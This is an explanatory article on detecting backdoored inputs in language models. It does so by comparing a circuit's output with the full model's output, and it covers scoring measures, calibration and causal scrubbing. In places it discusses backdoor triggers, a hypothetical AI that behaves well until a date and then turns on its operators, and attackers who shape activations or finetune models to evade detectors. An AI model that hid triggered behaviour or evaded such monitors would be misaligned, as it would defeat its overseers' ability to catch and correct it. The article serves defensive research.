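# Flagging anomalous inputs by the gap between a circuit's output and the full model's output

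## Circuits, backdoors and the idea of flagging inputs by mechanism

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to identify when a neural network produces an output through an unusual internal mechanism, whether or not the output looks unusual. One method uses a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the full network's behaviour on some set of ordinary inputs. The method runs both the circuit and the full network on a new input and compares their outputs. If they disagree, something outside the circuit has affected the output in a way it normally does not, and the input is flagged for closer inspection. The usual test case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that a particular pattern in the input triggers.

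### What a circuit is

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the text to others, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and components in later layers read from that total. The model can therefore be drawn as a computational graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP layers. An edge connects two nodes if the later one can read the earlier one's output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into logits, one raw score for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), with a higher logit meaning a higher probability.

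A circuit is a subset of this graph's components or edges that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour. Everything else in the graph is the circuit's complement. Researchers ablate the complement to see what the circuit computes by itself. They replace each activation in the complement (the vector that a component outputs) with a value that does not depend on the current input, and let the rest of the model run normally. To ablate a single edge, they change only what one component passes to one other. M(x) is the full model's output on an input x, and C(x) is the output when the complement is ablated. Faithfulness is how closely C reproduces M, usually averaged over a dataset.

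*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that later research often returns to. The circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues found heads that carry out roughly these steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads use this information to make the name mover heads attend less to "John", and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

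Each head's ablation value is its average activation over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average keeps the sentence's grammar but loses the information about which name is repeated. Performance is measured by F, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over many sentences. F is 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit's value differs from this by 0.46, so the circuit achieves about 87% of the model's performance.

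The 87% figure can hide errors on individual inputs, because F is averaged over sentences before the difference is taken. A circuit that overshoots the model on half the inputs and undershoots it equally on the other half would count as perfectly faithful. This matters little for a claim about how the model does the task in general, but it matters a lot for a method that must judge each input separately. Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder circuit with fewer heads. Its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full 26-head circuit's, although further ablations showed that it was less complete.

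Ablation can also change what the surviving components do. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They ablated only attention heads, so the MLP layers ran as usual in both the circuit and the model. A comparison built on their circuit would therefore miss any planted behaviour that uses only the MLP layers and the circuit's own heads.

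### Why a backdoor can be invisible at the output

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but behaves as the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger. Attackers commonly plant this behaviour by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. In images, the trigger may be a patch of pixels or a change too faint for people to notice. In text, it may be a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic.

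Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, illustrate the difficulty with an image classifier that can answer "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it carries a checkerboard trigger. Both produce the same ordinary label. Comparing the label with the correct answer would catch the cases where the trigger causes an error, but correct answers are rarely available when a system is in use.

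A wrong output alone is also not enough to tell whether the error was planted. Suppose someone trains GPT-2 small to name the giver instead of the recipient whenever one particular word appears in the sentence. The output "John" is then wrong, but untampered GPT-2 small is also wrong fairly often. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. When Wang and colleagues added a natural sentence that mentions the recipient a second time, the model preferred the giver's name in 23% of cases.

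In the usual set-up, the defender has the model and a trusted set, a collection of inputs believed to be free of triggers, but does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Keenan and colleagues explain that the field studies this artificial situation because researchers cannot readily obtain models that reason deceptively on their own, and a backdoor at least gives them a known abnormal mechanism to score a detector against.

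### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano posed the general problem in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an account of joint work with Mark Xu. (The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, does theoretical research on AI alignment. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model internally represents as true.) His example is a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of a safe diamond because the diamond will be safe, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The problem is how to tell these predictions apart when the pictures are identical.

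Christiano proposes looking at the reasons for the model's prediction. We would first collect a dataset in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, then find an explanation, π, of how the model's weights produce this regularity. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, we would ask whether π explains that prediction too. More abstractly, given a function f, a dataset D on which f varies around its mean E[f], and a new input x\*, we would ask how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on D, and how much from something new.

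Backdoor detection is the first empirical problem on his list because it provides "two qualitatively different mechanisms" in one model and an unambiguous way to score a method. He distinguishes it from the harder task of deciding whether a model has a backdoor by inspecting it at rest. In backdoor detection, the defender sees the triggered input and only has to recognise it as an attack. He notes that the task becomes hard again if the defender must commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to build the backdoor.

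Christiano conceded that ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation". ARC's own candidate was a theory of heuristic arguments, which are arguments about a computation that are weaker than proofs and open to revision. He also named causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research for testing interpretations of a network, as a plausible alternative.

### One explanation, or any explanation

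The proposal includes two tests, which can give opposite results on the same input. The simpler one, here called the fixed-explanation test, uses a single explanation, found once on trusted data, and flags an input when that explanation fails to account for the model's behaviour on it.

Christiano's appendix gives a reason to want something stricter. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in the trusted data, tampering may have had some small probability there, and the best explanation of the model's behaviour would then include tampering as one mechanism among others. An input with tampering would pass, since π covers it. His remedy, which one can call the worst-case test, is to look at parts of the explanation. Suppose the behaviour has N separate reasons, which occur with probabilities p₁ to p_N on the trusted data, and that all the bad reasons together make up no more than a small share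 ε. Any set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the total:

Σ_{k∈S} p_k ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The method is to find, for each new input, the plausibly good set that explains the least of the behaviour, and to treat the input as suspect if that set explains none of it.

In a constructed example, the reasons are A, B and T, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2995 and 0.0005, and ε is 0.001. The set {A, B} covers 0.9995 of the total, so it is plausibly good. Any set missing A or B falls well short. Every plausibly good set therefore contains B, so an input that depends on B passes. An input that depends on T fails, because {A, B} does not explain it. The fixed-explanation test, with A, B and T in its explanation, would have passed the input that depends on T.

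Xu illustrated the intuition with numbers in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023). If dropping a mechanism removes a thousandth of our ability to predict the model on the training data, but all of it on one particular input, then the model handles that input in a way it hardly ever used on the training data.

The stricter test can flag harmless inputs. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a behaviour with a billion equally important causes and an ε of one in a billion. Any single cause is then dispensable, so the test cannot distinguish a harmless input that happens to rely on one of them from tampering. Christiano thought such false alarms were manageable and worried more about novelty, which is a problem for both tests. If the trusted data contain no robberies, a clever and welcome defence against a robber is a new reason for the diamond to be safe, so both tests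 may flag it.

### Putting a circuit where the explanation was

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) connects anomaly detection to circuits. If we know which parts of a model matter on trusted inputs, we can watch for inputs on which other parts start to matter, even if we don't understand how any of the parts work. A circuit identifies the parts that matter. Jenner suggested searching for a circuit that performs well on trusted data under causal scrubbing, then flagging inputs on which it performs much worse. He added that this is difficult in practice, because one has to decide which circuits to search over and how to search efficiently.

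An example from the interview with Filan shows why ablation makes sense here. Filan imagined an AI system that checks the date every day, behaves well until day 50 and then turns on its operators. Its training ends before day 50. Xu replied that any honest explanation of the good behaviour has to include the claim that the check always comes out the same way. That claim becomes false on day 50, so the explanation fails. Ablation with average values from trusted inputs builds a similar assumption into the circuit. A component whose output never varies on the trusted set can go into the complement without changing the circuit's output on that set, because its average equals its actual value. When a trigger changes the component's output, the full model responds to the change but the circuit still uses the old average, so their outputs diverge.

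When the explanation is a circuit, the fixed-explanation test requires finding one faithful circuit and comparing its output with the model's on each new input. The worst-case test requires searching, for each new input, for a circuit that is faithful on the trusted set but fails on that input. The number of subsets of a graph grows exponentially with its size, so in practice the search can cover only some of the possible circuits.

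The two tests can give different results when a model has redundant circuits. Wang and colleagues describe a toy model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the right answer, so each is a faithful circuit by itself. If a harmless input disables one of them, the model still answers correctly using the other. The fixed-explanation test raises an alarm only if the original search returned the disabled sub-circuit. The worst-case test always raises one, provided its search is thorough.

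A circuit contains less information than the explanation Christiano had in mind, because it records which parts of the model are in use but not how they are used. He hoped to catch a model that answers honestly during training and strategically afterwards, and he expected both behaviours to "involve the same parts of the model", with different mechanisms driving the variation. If the parts are the same, a circuit that contains them will reproduce both behaviours, and comparing its output with the full model's will not reveal the change. Backdoors are easier to detect only to the extent that training puts them in components or connections that the ordinary task does not use.

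Circuits have the advantage that people can find them. Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the likely bottleneck is finding explanations at all. He gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it.

### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection checks whether an input, or the activations it causes, lies far from the trusted data. Xu illustrates how mechanistic detection differs with a system that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than before. The numbers are outliers, but a mechanistic detector should not flag them if the system adds them by the same algorithm. Conversely, Alignment Research Center notes that a model might process an innocuous input from the familiar distribution in an abnormal way.

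Comparing a circuit's output with the full model's comes closer to flagging inputs by mechanism, because it counts only departures that affect the output. Suppose a head outside the circuit produces a vector unlike anything in the trusted set, but nothing downstream depends on it. A detector that measures the distance between activation patterns may raise an alarm, even though the circuit and the model still agree. The difference could also matter for security, since Keenan and colleagues point to work in which attackers evaded such detectors by shaping a model's activations to look normal. The argument so far doesn't guarantee that a circuit comparison would hold up better against such an attacker.

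The separation is imperfect, though, because researchers find a circuit using particular data, and harmless inputs from elsewhere may need components that the model didn't need for that data. In sentences that mention the recipient twice, Wang and colleagues saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra mention, a pattern absent from the data they had used to build and test the circuit. They said their analysis did not cover this pattern. A disagreement between circuit and model on such a sentence would be evidence that the sentence differs from that data, but not yet evidence of a backdoor.

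### From the proposal to experiments

ARC worked mostly on theory. The turn to experiments is clearest in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* by Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), a companion to Jenner's introduction. They set aside the search for a principled definition of "reasons" and proposed to build benchmarks of increasing difficulty and develop methods alongside them. Each task consists of a function (in practice a neural network), a distribution of trusted inputs on which the function is assumed to behave normally, and a distribution of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may have access to untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels.

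Several of their projects are directly relevant to circuits. They wanted interpretability methods tested on anomaly detection benchmarks, partly as a way to grade the methods, since one can measure whether a proposed mechanism helps catch anomalies, while judging whether it amounts to understanding is a matter of taste. They listed the worst-case test as a separate project, which would search for any explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input. They also proposed attacking the detectors, for example by finetuning models to evade them.

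They doubted the test bed because data poisoning explicitly trains the bad behaviour into a model, whereas the worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without ever having done so in training. A method may work on planted backdoors because of that explicit training. They also warned that simple baselines would probably be much stronger than the interpretability techniques of the time. A later report from the research group EleutherAI, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, supports this warning, since none of the mechanistic methods it tried consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

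## Computing the divergence score for one input

The divergence score measures how far the circuit's output on an input lies from the full model's output on the same input.

### The algorithm

The defender first divides the trusted set at random into a fitting set and a calibration set, and then:

1. finds a circuit on the fitting set, taking the ablation values from the same inputs;
2. runs the full model on the new input x and records its output, M(x);
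3. runs the model on x again with the complement ablated and records the circuit's output, C(x);
4. computes the score s(x) = D(M(x), C(x)), where D is a measure of the difference between two outputs;
5. flags x if s(x) exceeds a high quantile of the calibration inputs' scores, for example the value that 99% of them stay below.

The closest published version of this calculation is in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which also scores each input separately, but to test circuits rather than to detect backdoors.

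Researchers can find the circuit by hand, as Wang and colleagues did, or with an algorithm such as ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. One edge at a time, it replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted input, a sentence that lacks the pattern under study. If this increases the average gap between the remaining graph's output and the model's output on the fitting inputs by less than a set amount, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

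ACDC should also remove an edge that matters only under a trigger, since it has no effect on clean fitting inputs.

Step 3 is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so the input to a later component Y contains a separate term for each earlier component X. If the edge from X to Y is outside the circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso subtract X's current term from Y's input and add the term X produces on a corrupted input.

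The code should ablate exactly the edges that the search left out. Many circuit studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls this source-level evaluation and reports that it raised the apparent accuracy of circuits for a copying task by up to 85 percentage points. In a detector, source-level evaluation could restore the edge that a backdoor uses, and the circuit would then respond to the trigger just as the model does.

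Scoring one input takes two forward passes (complete runs of the network from input to output), one for M(x) and one for C(x). If the model is in use anyway, the detector adds only the second. This assumes the defender has computed the ablation values in advance, which is possible if they are averages. If they come from a corrupted input chosen for x, recording its activations takes a third pass. A fixed pool of corrupted inputs avoids the third pass, because the defender can store their activations once. Averaging the score over R corrupted inputs from such a pool takes 1 + R passes. The circuit's pass usually takes about as much compute as the model's, however small the circuit is, because standard code runs every component and then overwrites the outputs of the ones it ablates.

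The defender does the remaining computation only once. Scoring m calibration inputs takes 2m passes. ACDC needs far more because it tests edges one by one, but other search methods need fewer passes than ACDC. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, can score all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass.

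### Measures of difference

Let p be the probabilities that the full model assigns to the possible next tokens at the position where the answer belongs, and q the circuit's probabilities at the same position. (For a longer answer, the defender would have to combine the scores from several positions, for example by taking the largest.) The most common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

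KL(M‖C) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

KL(M‖C) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The model's probability weights each token's term, so the result is large when the model assigns high probability to a token to which the circuit assigns low probability. Conmy and colleagues use this direction, as do uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. The opposite direction, KL(C‖M), swaps p and q and is large when the circuit assigns high probability to a token to which the model assigns low probability.

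Jensen–Shannon divergence treats the two outputs alike. It compares each of them with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and it stays finite even if rounding turns one of the probabilities into zero.

To use logit difference, the defender chooses two tokens, a and b, and subtracts b's logit from a's in both the full model and the circuit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that this difference equals the log-odds between the two tokens, ln(p_a / p_b). The score is the absolute gap between the model's log-odds and the circuit's. The absolute value is necessary because the circuit's log-odds can exceed the model's. In one run of an early version of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues saw the circuit's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was about 3.55.

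Loss difference requires the correct answer, y. The loss is −ln of the probability that an output gives to y, so the circuit's loss minus the model's is ln(p_y / q_y).

### A two-class example

In a constructed example, a model chooses between two classes, and the first is correct for both inputs. On a clean input, the model gives the classes probabilities of (0.90, 0.10) and the circuit gives (0.85, 0.15). On a triggered input, the model gives (0.05, 0.95) and the circuit gives (0.80, 0.20). The trigger reverses the model's answer but barely changes the circuit's output, because the circuit lacks the edge that carries the trigger's effect.

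| Measure | Clean input | Triggered input | What it requires | What it ignores or plays down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(M‖C) | 0.011 | 1.34 | Both outputs | Tokens that the model considers unlikely |
| KL(C‖M) | 0.012 | 1.91 | Both outputs | Tokens that the circuit considers unlikely |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.003 | 0.33 | Both outputs | Tokens that both consider unlikely |
| Logit difference (absolute gap) | 0.46 | 4.33 | A choice of two tokens | All other tokens |
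| Loss difference (circuit minus model) | +0.06 | −2.77 | The correct answer | How probability is spread over wrong answers |

Every measure separates the two inputs, but the circuit's loss on the triggered input is lower than the model's (0.22 nats versus 3.00), the opposite of what one might expect. A detector that flags inputs where the circuit's loss is higher than the model's would therefore miss the trigger and rank this input as less suspicious than the clean one. Jenner's suggestion of flagging inputs where the circuit performs much worse has this problem if "worse" means further from the correct answer.

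The same pattern occurs without any backdoor. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) tested four circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Since the test allowed only two names, a circuit that failed to reproduce an error gave the correct answer. A large negative loss difference can therefore come from an ordinary model error as well as from a trigger.

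Using the model's own choice as y avoids both the sign problem and the need for a label. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare the circuit's choice with the model's. On the triggered input, the model chooses the second class, and the circuit's loss on that class exceeds the model's by ln(0.95/0.20), about 1.56 nats. In recorded text, the next word supplies a true label, but there is none when the model is generating new text.

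### Choosing a measure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting logit difference most when they disagree. That advice suits researchers who know which two answers the model is choosing between, but a defender doesn't know what a trigger will make the model output. If a trigger made GPT-2 small continue with an insult and left the logits of "Mary" and "John" unchanged, the logit difference wouldn't reveal the change, while both KL divergences would rise. Conmy and colleagues found KL(M‖C) to be the simplest and most robust measure for finding circuits, although it did badly on one of their tasks.

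KL can miss large logit changes when the model is nearly certain of a token. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. Its logit has to rise by 9.22 if the others stay the same, but its log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats. If the circuit gave 99% and the model 99.9999%, KL(M‖C) would also be about 0.01, no higher than for the clean input in the table. KL could therefore miss a trigger that only raises the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway, while logit difference could detect it.

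The direction of KL matters most when a trigger changes a small part of the distribution. Suppose the circuit gives a token a probability of 5%, and the trigger lowers it to one in a million in the full model while the other tokens keep their proportions. KL(M‖C) is then 0.05 nats and KL(C‖M) is 0.49. If the trigger instead raises a token from one in a million to 5%, the two values swap. KL(M‖C) is therefore better at detecting tokens that the trigger makes more likely, and KL(C‖M) at detecting tokens that it makes less likely. Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.02 in both cases, and whether that is enough to flag the input depends on how high clean inputs score.

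Researchers who evaluate circuits often divide the circuit's effect by the model's instead, so that a ratio of 1 means perfect reproduction. This works badly for single inputs. Wu and colleagues studied how far GPT-2 small's preference between singular and plural verbs shifts when a sentence that calls for one form is replaced by a sentence that calls for the other. For one sentence the ratio differed from 1 by as much as 20, although the same procedure gave small differences for most sentences built from that template. Such extremes usually occurred when the model's own shift was close to zero, so dividing by it made even a small gap huge. Using the gap without dividing avoids the ratio's tendency to flag inputs on which the model is merely undecided.

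When two distributions are nearly equal, the usual formulas for KL subtract numbers of almost the same size, and rounding errors can be larger than the difference. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. When they scored single-edge ablations in GPT-2 models at 32-bit precision, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or off by more than 10%. Those errors affected scores below about 10⁻⁶ nats, so they would affect a detector only if its circuit reproduced the model almost perfectly. At 16-bit precision, however, errors of 1% or more are common at around 10⁻³ nats, which a good circuit might well reach on clean inputs.

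Setting negative values to zero, the standard advice to PyTorch users, doesn't solve the problem, because many of the wrong values are positive. Yang and colleagues recommend working from the logits instead of rounded probabilities, and adding up terms that cannot be negative. One such sum is Σ (p_i ln(p_i / q_i) − p_i + q_i), which equals KL(M‖C) because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

### Setting the threshold

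A score of 1.34 nats is hard to interpret without the scores of clean inputs for comparison. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso scored a million pairs of clean and corrupted sentences for a circuit that performs indirect object identification. The average KL(M‖C) was 5.15 nats and the 99th percentile was 9.25, so the triggered input from the two-class example would not have stood out. For the year-completion task, with corrupted sentences that shared the original's event and century, the average was 0.08 and the standard deviation was 0.06, so a score of 1.34 would have been about 20 standard deviations above the average.

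A threshold is therefore valid only for one combination of circuit, ablation method and measure, including details such as the number of sentences used to compute average ablation values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a circuit appears more faithful as that number grows.

The calibration inputs must not be used to choose the circuit. The search keeps the edges that bring the circuit's output close to the model's on the fitting inputs, and some of those edges may matter only for a few of those inputs. Scores on the fitting set will therefore tend to be lower than scores on new clean inputs from the same source, so a threshold taken from the fitting set would be too low and would cause more false alarms than the defender intended. The size of this gap in scores depends on how closely the search adapts to its data. It may adapt considerably, since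 Wu and colleagues report that EAP-IG, a leading gradient-based search, can return quite different circuits for different samples of the same data.

The ablation values introduce a milder version of the same bias. Suppose an edge's contribution varies across clean inputs with variance σ², and its ablation value is its average over n fitting inputs. The expected squared distance from that value is σ²(1 − 1/n) for the fitting inputs and σ²(1 + 1/n) for new ones. With 100 fitting inputs the two differ by only 2%, but the bias is easy to avoid. Zhang and colleagues kept their discovery, validation and test prompts separate, including the prompts that supplied ablation values.

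Conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods for turning scores into decisions with a known error rate, gives an exact rule for the threshold. Let α be the false alarm rate the defender will accept, and sort the m calibration scores from lowest to highest. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, and proves that a new input's score exceeds it with probability at most α if the input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th score.

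*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes an equivalent rule, which gives each input a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (m + 1)

The detector flags x if the p-value of x is at most α. The added 1 keeps the p-value above zero, which limits how strict the detector can be. With fewer than 99 calibration inputs, the p-value is always above 1%, so a detector with α = 1% would never flag anything.

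The false alarm rate of α is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) stresses. The actual rate with the defender's one set may be higher. If no two scores are equal, the actual rate for α = 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points with 999 calibration inputs and about 1 percentage point with 99.

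A defender who wants more certainty about the threshold can use a result that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove for estimating worst cases. To be 95% sure that the threshold is no lower than the true 99th percentile, the defender sets it at the 99.5th percentile of 1,049 independent scores. Being 99.9% sure about the 99.9th percentile requires 31,236 scores and a similar margin above the target percentile. Pairing each input with many corrupted inputs does not reduce the number of inputs needed. In their main experiment, they had a million pairs made from 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs, but for this purpose they counted them as only 1,000 independent samples.

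These rules limit false alarms on clean inputs like those in the calibration set, but they don't guarantee that the detector will catch any triggered inputs. They also assume that the calibration set is clean, an assumption that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) questions. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, only nine scores lie above the threshold. If ten triggered inputs were in the set and had the ten highest scores, the threshold would be the score of a triggered input. Triggered inputs in the fitting set could do more damage, because the search might then detect that the backdoor's edge affects the output and keep that edge in the circuit.

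### The additive example

A simplified model makes it possible to work out exactly how design choices change the score. In this constructed example, the output f(x) is a single number, such as a logit difference, and is the sum of the contributions c_e(x) of all the edges e in the graph:

f(x) = Σ_e c_e(x)

A circuit K keeps some of these edges and replaces the contribution of every other edge with a constant ablation value, a_e:

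f_K(x) = Σ_{e in K} c_e(x) + Σ_{e not in K} a_e

The contributions of the edges in K cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so the score depends only on the edges outside the circuit:

s(x) = |f(x) − f_K(x)| = |Σ_{e not in K} (c_e(x) − a_e)|

The backdoor is a single edge, t, which contributes c_t(x) = 0 on clean inputs and d when the trigger is present. If the ablation values are averages over clean inputs, then a_t = 0. Let r be the sum of c_e(x) − a_e over the other edges outside the circuit. The trigger changes the score from |r| to |r + d| if t is outside the circuit, but the score stays at |r| if t is in the circuit, because d then appears in both outputs and cancels.

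The two-class example fits this description if f is the log-odds of the first class. On the clean input, the model's log-odds are 0.46 above the circuit's, so r = 0.46. On the triggered input, they are 4.33 below the circuit's. If r is the same for both inputs, d is about −4.79. A weaker trigger of the same sign could lower the score. If d were −0.46, the model and the circuit would give the same log-odds.

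Wu and colleagues also use sums of separate branches to compare methods of scoring edges. They justify this by noting that the residual stream is a sum, and that a sum of branches is a first approximation to more complicated ways of combining them. In the additive example, each edge contributes the same amount whatever happens to the others. The approximation breaks down when ablating one component changes what another contributes, as with the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

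## Using a causal-scrubbing hypothesis in place of a circuit

Unlike a circuit, a causal-scrubbing hypothesis specifies what the retained parts of a model compute, so it can help to check whether they are working as usual. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2022) introduced the method to test how well an interpretation explains a model's behaviour on a dataset. Another version of the write-up, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describes the method as randomly swapping activations for others that "mean the same thing according to the interpretation".

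### The hypothesis and the algorithm

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a correspondence between them. The first graph, G, is the model's computational graph. Researchers may redraw it, for example by grouping several computations into one node, as long as it still gives the same output on every input in the dataset. The second, I, is the interpretation graph, and each of its nodes computes a simple feature of the input. The correspondence, c, maps each node of I to a different node of G. Every edge in I must have a matching edge between the corresponding nodes of G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant.

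In one of Redwood's illustrations, a model reads three numbers. Nodes A, B and C each process them, and node D combines the results. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of these is true. C and the third number don't matter. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. Testing this doesn't require knowing how A's activation encodes the answer.

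To make many swaps at once, causal scrubbing unfolds G into a tree in which every path from the input to the output starts from its own copy of the input. A can then receive one input while B and C receive others. The algorithm starts at the output with a reference input and works backwards. To compute a node's activation, it does the following:

1. For each parent of the node that has a counterpart in I, it draws a random input from the dataset that agrees with the reference on that counterpart's feature. It computes the parent's activation by this same procedure, with the drawn input as the new reference.
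2. It draws one more input, with no restriction, and takes the activations of all the unimportant parents from it.
3. It runs the node on the activations it has collected.

If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), A might receive an input based on (8, 0, 4) and B one based on (1, 9, 2), while C might run on (2, 1, 6). D then combines the three results. If the hypothesis is correct, D's output should hardly change.

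All the unimportant parents of a node share one random input. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the graph represents an attention layer as a single node or as one node per head.

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. A related method also makes swaps that should change the output, and checks whether it changes as the interpretation predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory behind this method in *Causal Abstraction*.

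### Scoring a single input

Redwood's code draws a new reference input for every run and averages the results. To score one input, x, the defender would instead use x as the reference in every run and draw the replacements from the fitting set. The graph should end at the model's logits instead of its loss, so that the score doesn't require a correct answer. R runs then give R scrubbed outputs, S₁(x) to S_R(x), and one possible score is

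s(x) = (1/R) Σ_j D(M(x), S_j(x))

where D is any of the measures of difference from the previous section. If a correct answer is available, the defender can compare losses instead.

The defender can instead average the scrubbed outputs first and compare the average with M(x). This removes some of the randomness from the replacements, but it can also hide differences between the individual runs and the model. Suppose the model gives two classes probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), and two scrubbed runs give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average equals the model's output, so the score is zero, although each run differs from the model by a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. With either method, the defender should use the same number of runs for calibration inputs as for new inputs.

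The algorithm's first replacements must agree with x, but every later one must agree with a trusted input drawn earlier, so the scrubbed output depends on x only through the features directly below the output. If these features can take only a few combinations of values, the defender can compute the scrubbed outputs for each combination in advance. Scoring x then takes one ordinary forward pass and a calculation of x's features. Without this precomputation, the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output. In Redwood's study of a model that checks parentheses, a single scrubbed run combined up to 51 different inputs.

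The dependence on a few features also limits the score's usefulness, because someone must write a program that computes them from the raw input. That's easy for parentheses, but for indirect object identification the program has to recognise names and find the one that occurs only once. That name is the right answer, so the program could compare it with the model's answer directly. Scrubbing adds a record of how the model normally responds to inputs with those features, including how confident it is.

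### When no trusted input matches

In Redwood Research's version, the reference input belongs to the dataset, so at least one input always matches it: itself. If there are no others, the swap changes nothing and that part of the hypothesis goes untested. Redwood notes that this happens in practice, since probably only one text on the web has a particular first name at three given positions and a particular last name at three others. The problem is worse for a detector because x is not in the trusted set, so there may be no matching input at all, which leaves the algorithm with nothing to substitute at that node.

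The defender could use x's own activation, but that would let a trigger back in at the node where nothing can be compared. The defender could also accept inputs whose features are only approximately equal. Strict causal scrubbing does not allow such swaps, which makes it awkward for features that vary continuously. Redwood experimented with a generalised version in which the hypothesis gives each possible swap a probability, but reported several unresolved conceptual problems. Finally, the defender could generate matching inputs instead of searching for them, which would be simple for sentences built from a template but much harder for ordinary text.

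The defender could also give x an infinite score when it has no match. That works only if clean inputs rarely lack a match. If ten of 999 calibration inputs had no match, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would be infinite and the detector would never flag anything. Even when the rule works, it flags rare combinations of features, which is closer to ordinary anomaly detection than to detecting a change of mechanism.

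### What scrubbing can expose that a circuit cannot

Suppose an attacker modifies node A in Redwood's three-number example so that it outputs "not greater than 3" whenever the third number is 13. On the input (5, 1, 13), the first number is greater than 3 and the second isn't, so the correct output is "yes", but the modified model outputs "no". A circuit that keeps node A, with all its inputs, and ablates C also outputs "no", because it runs node A on the triggered input. The two outputs agree, so the input isn't flagged. A scrubbed run instead takes node A's activation from a trusted input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4), and outputs "yes". This differs from the full model's output, so the input is flagged even though the trigger acts entirely inside the circuit.

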